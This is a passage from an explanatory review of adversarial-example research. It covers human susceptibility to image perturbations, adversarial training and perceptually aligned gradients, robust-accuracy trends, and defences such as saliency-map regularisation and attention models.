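An irrelevant sentence can cause errors even when it doesn't suggest a different answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added short texts to mathematics problems given to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They searched for texts that caused errors in a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then used them on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. The chance of a wrong answer more than doubled when they added the remark that cats sleep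 for most of their lives.

A fact about cats shares almost no words with a typical problem and contains no number that could be mistaken for the solution, so neither word overlap nor a competing answer explains the error well. The models may try to use the extra sentence because they learned from exercises in which nearly every sentence matters. Alternatively, any unusual ending may disturb the calculation. The model's written steps could help to distinguish these explanations. If a model brings the cats into its working, it has treated them as part of the problem. If it never mentions them but still makes more arithmetic mistakes than it does after other sentences of the same length, something else must be causing the mistakes. The steps aren't a complete record of what the model computes, so researchers would also need to intervene on its activations, as they have done with CLIP.

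## Are people influenced by the same changes?

People still name the right object in an adversarial example, but the perturbation could bias them slightly towards the model's wrong answer. If it does, it must contain features of the target class that human vision also responds to, despite being very different from the model, so the perturbation can't work only by exploiting a flaw in one network.

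Experiments have found such a slight bias with perturbations from ordinary networks. When the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks, people often report a different object. No experiment described here has made people err as the machines do, naming the wrong object with near certainty after a change too faint to notice.

People can also guess a machine's answer without being fooled by the picture themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines gave to fooling images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, and the rest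 seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each. They followed each picture with ten random black-and-white patterns to limit further processing of it. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes under these conditions even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect from altering a picture shows up in the error rate.

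The researchers attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges of the picture, as the eye does. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual 8. The perturbations were noticeable, but people with unlimited time would generally still have named the original object.

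People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures, but this could be because the perturbation degraded the pictures. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its match with the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers given by two networks outside the ten. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later analysed the same human data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They estimated that the upright perturbation raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the control did.

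In another test, neither option was correct. A participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". Merely making the picture harder to recognise wouldn't favour either option, but people chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

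This is better evidence than the error rates. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They point out that the upright perturbation may hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The original object was the same in both, so it couldn't determine the answer. The researchers used six networks to make the perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, and tested almost 400 people in each experiment.

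The table gives an example of each design. The third column shows how far the share of people's choices that matched the networks' predictions exceeded 50%, as a 95% confidence interval over all budgets.

| The two versions | Question | Bias, in percentage points | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more or less cat-like to the networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 | One version is sharper |
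| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 | One version looks more distorted |
| An omelette, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or: which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 | People interpret the odd question differently |

The omelette design is the most convincing because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question. If people had always chosen the sharper or more distorted picture, their choices wouldn't have changed.

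The effect on people was small. At a budget of 2 steps, they chose the predicted omelette 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations. If observers follow the perturbation on some trials and guess on the rest, these rates would mean that people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that the perturbations biased participants' forced choices, even though participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. People also made few errors when classifying single attacked pictures, even at 16 steps.

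Perturbations from convolutional networks and from vision transformers both biased people's choices. In a direct comparison, people more often chose the image perturbed using a transformer as closer to the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. Shape may therefore explain part of the influence.

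### Changing what people report

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal classes. They made the perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

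The perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 30 changes each colour value by about 20 brightness steps, and is 2.5 times as long as a full 8/255 perturbation. It is still small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of this length hardly affects what people recognise.

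At a length of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose something other than the original class about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Neither the ordinary network's perturbations nor blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had a targeted effect. Varying the display time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption, so it doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse.

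These answers may not be mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as disrupted if it differs from the original picture's label. If the perturbation has added a recognisable dog to a picture of a bird, "dog" may be a fair description, and the picture is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Changes within the usual budget can also influence people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 and showed people the attacked images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that people would label about 90% of all attacked images correctly, because the other 10% no longer fit their original labels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that after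 an attack at the same budget, both the model and most people called a house a road. Tests of robust accuracy count such answers as errors, so a network that matched people perfectly would score below 100%.

The same method can make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered images to raise an adversarially trained network's logit for the correct class. People then identified animals more accurately, and the benefit grew with the size of the change allowed. Ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast didn't help.

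Talbot and colleagues also used these pictures to teach beginners to recognise moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. On unaltered test pictures, the beginners' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than that of a control group. The experiment resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with people in place of the new network. But the beginners also started with easier pictures, so the gain can't be attributed to the perturbations alone.

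### Why do robustly trained networks affect people more?

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features, so the network has to use patterns that take a larger change to create or remove, such as outlines. To fool it, an attacker has to put those patterns into the picture, where people can recognise them.

The tilted classifier described earlier shows the same idea geometrically. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second input, which never varies in ordinary data, so following the gradient produces something unlike any real example. If training reduced the second input's weight from 10 to 0.1, the gradient would point almost entirely along the first input, and following it would turn an example of one class into something close to a real example of the other.

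*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) shows that this holds more generally. If a network is less sensitive to changes that lead away from the set of natural images than to changes within that set, its gradients lie approximately within the set. The paper also finds that a network can be either too robust or not robust enough, which may be why Gaziv's group got the strongest effects for a given perturbation size with a training budget of 3, rather than 1 or 10.

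Recordings from monkeys' brains support the link with shape. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, modelled the activity of face-selective areas in two macaques, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained, or robust, one. Both models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter pictures step by step, to raise or lower the predicted response. The correlation between the recorded responses and the intended steps was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The robust network's changes emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's changes affected local textures such as hair and fur. The correlations are averages from only five recording sites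 per monkey.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found a similar contrast in models that predict human brain-scan responses. Perturbations made with ordinary networks often failed to change other models' predictions, while those made with robust networks had more general effects and changed the pictures in meaningful ways. The researchers didn't scan people looking at the altered pictures, so these results cover only predicted responses.

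### Where people and robust networks still disagree

A network can use some of the same features as people and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks labelled differently. One network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The researchers set no limit on how far a picture could be from a natural photograph.

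Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because every human answer matched exactly one of the two networks being compared. But one network could have matched people far more often than the others did. In simulations, a network with human-like categories scored about 86%.

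Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that they hadn't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. Two robust networks had already disagreed about these pictures, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images, which leaves its decision boundaries elsewhere largely unconstrained.

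### What does this mean for bugs and features?

People's bias towards a specific target class shows that some perturbations contain more than the quirks of a single network. But the researchers used groups of two to ten networks to make the perturbations that biased people, which favours features the networks share. The results therefore don't show how often an attack on a single ordinary network works through such features.

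If an attack doesn't influence people, that doesn't show that it exploits a bug, either. The ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations had no targeted effect on people, but the relabelling experiment shows that perturbations from such a network can contain useful evidence. People may make little use of that evidence, and a test with nine answers and a short display could easily miss a bias of two percentage points.

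People and networks could also be influenced by the same changes because they share a weakness. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their experiments show that these patterns can bias people's choices, but not that the patterns help people recognise objects.

The answers people can choose from also affect the results. The bias varied between target classes. Someone who must choose from nine animals may answer "dog" without clearly seeing one. Averages can also hide differences between observers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images near networks' class boundaries to study why people give different answers to the same image.

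A more direct test would let people look at one picture for as long as they liked, describe it in their own words and rate their confidence. Researchers could compare equal-sized perturbations from an ordinary network, a group of networks, a robust network and Nakkiran's method, which produces perturbations that fool one network but hardly any others. If Nakkiran's perturbations had no more effect than random noise while the group's biased people, that would strengthen the case that the bias comes from shared features. Repeating the test with perturbations of 2 to 32 brightness steps would show how large a change must be before people describe the picture differently, and whether they ever become confident of the wrong answer while the change is still too faint to notice.

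## Can training change what a model relies on?

The networks whose perturbations changed people's answers had all gone through adversarial training. This training lowers accuracy and takes more computing time, and much of the protection disappears when an attacker makes larger changes to the input than those used in training.

### Attacking the network while it learns

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the loss small after the worst perturbation within the budget:

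min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part, the maximum over δ, is an attack on the current network. The outer part, the minimum over θ, is training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues alternated between the two:

1. They took a batch of training images and moved each to a random point within a budget of 8/255.
2. They kept the weights fixed and ran seven steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255.
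3. They computed the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, using the original labels, and adjusted the weights slightly.
4. They moved on to the next batch and attacked the updated network.

It isn't obvious that the third step works, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one to follow. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

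The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network learned to recognise the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces, and PGD still fooled it. On handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, while one trained with PGD had 88.4%.

The network also has to be large enough. Its decision boundary must keep the whole box of perturbations around each image on the correct side, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label.

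### Which features survive?

A linear classifier shows how this training changes reliance. Suppose that the two classes have labels +1 and −1, and that input i averages mᵢ for the first class and −mᵢ for the second. A positive weight wᵢ on this input adds wᵢmᵢ, on average, to the evidence for the correct class. An attacker who moves the input by ε against the label removes εwᵢ, which leaves

wᵢ(mᵢ − ε).

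Ordinary training uses any input with mᵢ above 0. Under attack, an input with mᵢ below ε does more harm than good, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero if the inputs vary independently within each class. In the artificial task with 900 weak inputs described earlier, mᵢ is 0.1 for the weak inputs and 0.9 for the strong one, so a model trained with ε at 0.2 uses only the strong input.

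After training, the model relies only on inputs whose average is larger than the largest change allowed in training. If training allowed changes of up to 0.2, the model would still rely on an input with an average of 0.3, but an attacker who could change that input by 0.4 would reverse the sign of its average.

### What does the network respond to afterwards?

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, only scaling and clipping the values. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Researchers call gradients that follow visible features in this way perceptually aligned gradients.

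Tsipras and colleagues also used the gradient to make much larger changes to images than those allowed in training, for example with an L2 limit of 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Images altered to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals. Those altered to fool adversarially trained networks often looked like real examples of another class, so large changes to these networks' answers required changes that people could recognize.

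Aligned gradients also occur with defences other than adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and the classifiers became significantly more robust. Robustness increased with alignment, and adding their objective to existing forms of adversarial training improved those too. But Srinivas and Bordt found that alignment declines again in networks that are too robust.

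The activations inside the network change as well. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the representation R(x), the activations of the last layer before the logits. They took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and searched for the δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered first photograph had nearly the same final-layer representation as the second, a completely different picture, but still looked like the first. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered photograph came to resemble the second.

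Engstrom and colleagues could match the representation in the ordinary network even when they kept δ small. In the robust network, they couldn't match it closely until they allowed a δ far longer than the changes used in training. The method also recovered recognisable pictures when it started from random noise and when the target was a kind of object missing from the training data, so the robust representation holds more information than it needs to tell the training classes apart. Raising a single entry of the representation produced a recognisable pattern, usually the same one whichever picture they started from.

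Adversarial training also makes networks more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures how far images that one network represents in the same way are also represented in the same way by another. ResNets matched each other well on this measure after ordinary training. After adversarial training, networks of different designs also matched well, as did networks trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes). This similarity may be one reason attacks transfer between robust networks. Robust networks can still disagree about images generated to make them disagree.

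### Fewer features, but not always a smaller circuit

In small artificial networks, Elimadi found that adversarial training removed exactly the features he had made weak. If it does so more generally, a robust model might be easier to understand. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), he tested this idea on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. He trained copies of the model on the same billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and others partly under attack. The attack changed the lists of numbers that represent the words, not the words themselves.

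The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The ordinary model and the most robust one both got more than 99% of these right, so any difference between them wasn't due to one being worse at the task. The task activated 1,196 sparse-autoencoder features in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one.

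Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the set of connections that produces the answer. He ranked the model's 32,491 connections by importance, left the top ones unchanged, and gave the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped. He then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained.

| Preference recovered | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
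|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Although the robust model had fewer active features, a rough account of its behaviour needed at least as many connections as one for the ordinary model. Only a nearly complete account needed far fewer. The last part of the ordinary model's preference seems to be spread over thousands of weak connections. That would fit the idea that ordinary training produces a model that adds up many small pieces of evidence, although Elimadi didn't test whether those connections carry non-robust features.

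The three other robust models that passed his checks gave similar results at 90% and 95%, and so did a pair trained on different text. The counts are approximate because he tested only certain circuit sizes, each about twice the last. Only one task allowed a fair comparison. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust model was clearly worse, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67.

### What does robustness cost?

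The first drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 94.1% to 87.8%. These drops are consistent with adversarial training discarding evidence that is weak but useful.

The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when they had only a few training images, especially of handwritten digits. In that case, training on perturbed copies works like having extra data. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than those trained normally.

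Strengthening the attack used in training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with 10-step and 30-step attacks. The longer attacks raised accuracy under a strong targeted attack from 29.5% to 36.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 70.7% to 63.6%.

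The second drawback is that training takes much more computation. Each step of PGD needs its own gradient, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with 30 steps takes about 31 times as much. Zoran and colleagues trained each model for 42 to 70 hours on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

The protection also covers only the perturbations in the formula. Mądry's digit network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger changes. A per-pixel limit doesn't include rotating the picture, shifting its pixels sideways or covering part of it with a patch. In an example described earlier, an attack that shifted pixels made an adversarially trained network label a cinema as a missile.

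### How far has robust accuracy risen?

On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, Mądry's 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. A 2023 network in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues kept 71.1% under AutoAttack, a harder test. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robust accuracy depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training data. From fitted curves, they predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people. If that estimate is right, the gap of about 16 percentage points between the 2024 network and people reflects a real difference in robustness. The slow predicted rise means that making networks larger is an inefficient way to close it.

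ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test it at the smaller budget of 4/255. In 2019, the two best models in Zoran's comparison kept about 47% accuracy at that budget when any wrong label counted as a successful attack. At 16/255, no model kept more than 10%. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as far less robust than human vision.

### Training a model to keep its map in place

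Successful attacks often move a classifier's saliency map, so some researchers have tried to stop the map from moving. Wu and colleagues added two terms to adversarial training. For the first, they cover the area that the Grad-CAM map marks and reward the network for changing its output as much as possible. This encourages the map to include everything the answer depends on. The second term penalises any difference between the maps of the original and attacked images. The full loss is

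αL_c + βL_r + γL_p,

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, L_r is the covering term and L_p is the term that keeps the map in place. Weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1 worked best.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, where the usual 8/255 is about 0.03.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training | With the map terms |
|---|---|---|---|
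| None | 78.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| One step towards the least likely class, 0.15 | 3.7% | 66.3% | 76.6% |
| Three steps of FGSM, 0.05 | 42.9% | 43.7% | 60.3% |
| Five steps of PGD, 0.1 | 0% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Twenty steps of PGD, 0.1 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The defence looks strong against one large step, but 20 small steps within a smaller budget defeat it almost completely. This doesn't show that the map terms would fail at the usual budget, because a budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, where adversarial training with PGD also gives little protection. Crawford's robust network kept 14.2% accuracy at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Wu and colleagues didn't include a PGD-trained network in their CIFAR-10 comparison, and they tested their ImageNet version only against weaker attacks.

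On handwritten digits, adding the map terms to PGD training raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 88.4% to 90.1%, but lowered it slightly under an iterated version of FGSM. Digits fill most of the picture, so controlling which part the map highlights may help little.

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the attack used in training. When Wu and colleagues trained their defence with one round of attack, it had only 6.0% accuracy against an iterated attack, compared with 71.5% when they trained it with two rounds. Removing either map term also reduced accuracy, so both terms gave some protection against the attacks tested.

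A more basic problem with this approach is that an attack can change the label while leaving the map almost unchanged, as earlier experiments showed. A network could therefore satisfy the term that keeps its map from changing and still give the wrong answer.

### Why do such defences need their own attacks?

Testing a defence against an attack used in its training reveals little about how it handles other attacks, so evaluators have to ask what a new attack could exploit. That depends on where the defence acts. Wu's map terms affect only training, so the finished model is an ordinary classifier. An attacker can ignore the map and run a long PGD attack on the label, checking for gradient masking. If a system also rejected pictures with unusual maps, the attacker would have to change the label while keeping the map normal. If the model produced its answer in several stages, the attacker would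 have to compute gradients through all of them.

Without such tests, a training method can seem more robust than it is, as happened with adversarial logit pairing. This method resembles the map-preserving term, but rewards a network for giving an image and its attacked version similar logits instead of similar maps. Zoran and colleagues note that logit pairing performed poorly once other researchers used stronger attacks.

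Zoran and colleagues built attention into their own classifier. A ResNet-152 turns the picture into a grid of keys and values, and a controller reads this grid up to 16 times. Each time, it forms queries from what it has read so far, so earlier reads influence which parts of the picture it attends to next. They trained the whole model adversarially and attacked it through all the stages.

With a budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen target label, the model kept 55.1% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD and 46.1% after 1,000. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the attention stage kept 36.2% after 1,000 steps. But when any wrong label counted as success, the attention model kept only 9.8%, compared with 6.3% for a ResNet-152. Targeted attacks are easier to defend against because the attacker can't just switch the label to a similar class, such as another breed of dog.

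An attack that didn't use gradients did no better than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking. Zoran and colleagues caution that PGD may not be the best attack on a model that works in stages, so the true robust accuracy could be lower.

The model was more robust than the ResNet on these tests, but attackers could still redirect its attention by adding something that resembled another object. In one example, the attack altered some branches in the background until they slightly resembled a bloodhound. Some of the model's attention heads stayed on the main object, others shifted to the branches, and the model gave the wrong label. In other cases, the attacked picture contained a coherent object that people could recognise, such as a beaver's head on a picture of a wallet.

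### Does training remove non-robust features?

Whether a feature is non-robust depends on the budget. A feature that takes a change of 13/255 to reverse counts as robust at a budget of 8/255 and non-robust at 16/255. The question is whether adversarial training removes the features that small changes can reverse, and which features remain.

Crawford's measurements are the clearest evidence that training can change what a model relies on. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average change needed to alter a network's features about fourfold, to 13/255. On photographs of house numbers, it about doubled that average, from 0.021 to 0.045. Adversarial training therefore makes a network rely much less on the most fragile features, but a larger change can still alter the features it uses afterwards.

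The next table shows the results of Crawford and colleagues' attacks on the robust CIFAR-10 network. As before, a successful attack counts as a bug if it hardly affects four other networks trained in the same way.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, the share of bugs was already down to 0.2% at 8/255. The robust network follows the same pattern at larger budgets, and at 32/255 almost all successful attacks on it are attacks on features. At 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the robust network were bugs, so training at a given budget doesn't remove every quirk within that budget. Some features also remain fragile, since images vary widely around the average of 13/255 and a change within 8/255 is enough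 for some of them.

Adversarial training stops a model from relying on many features that can be disrupted by changes within the size limit used in training, so an attacker needs larger changes to fool it. But people still name the right object after many changes that fool the trained model, so the model must still rely on some features that people don't use.

Training with ever larger budgets can't close this gap completely. At the largest budgets that Tsipras and colleagues used to make visible changes, an attacker can turn a picture into a real example of another class. Training a network to keep the original label for such a picture would teach it to give wrong answers.
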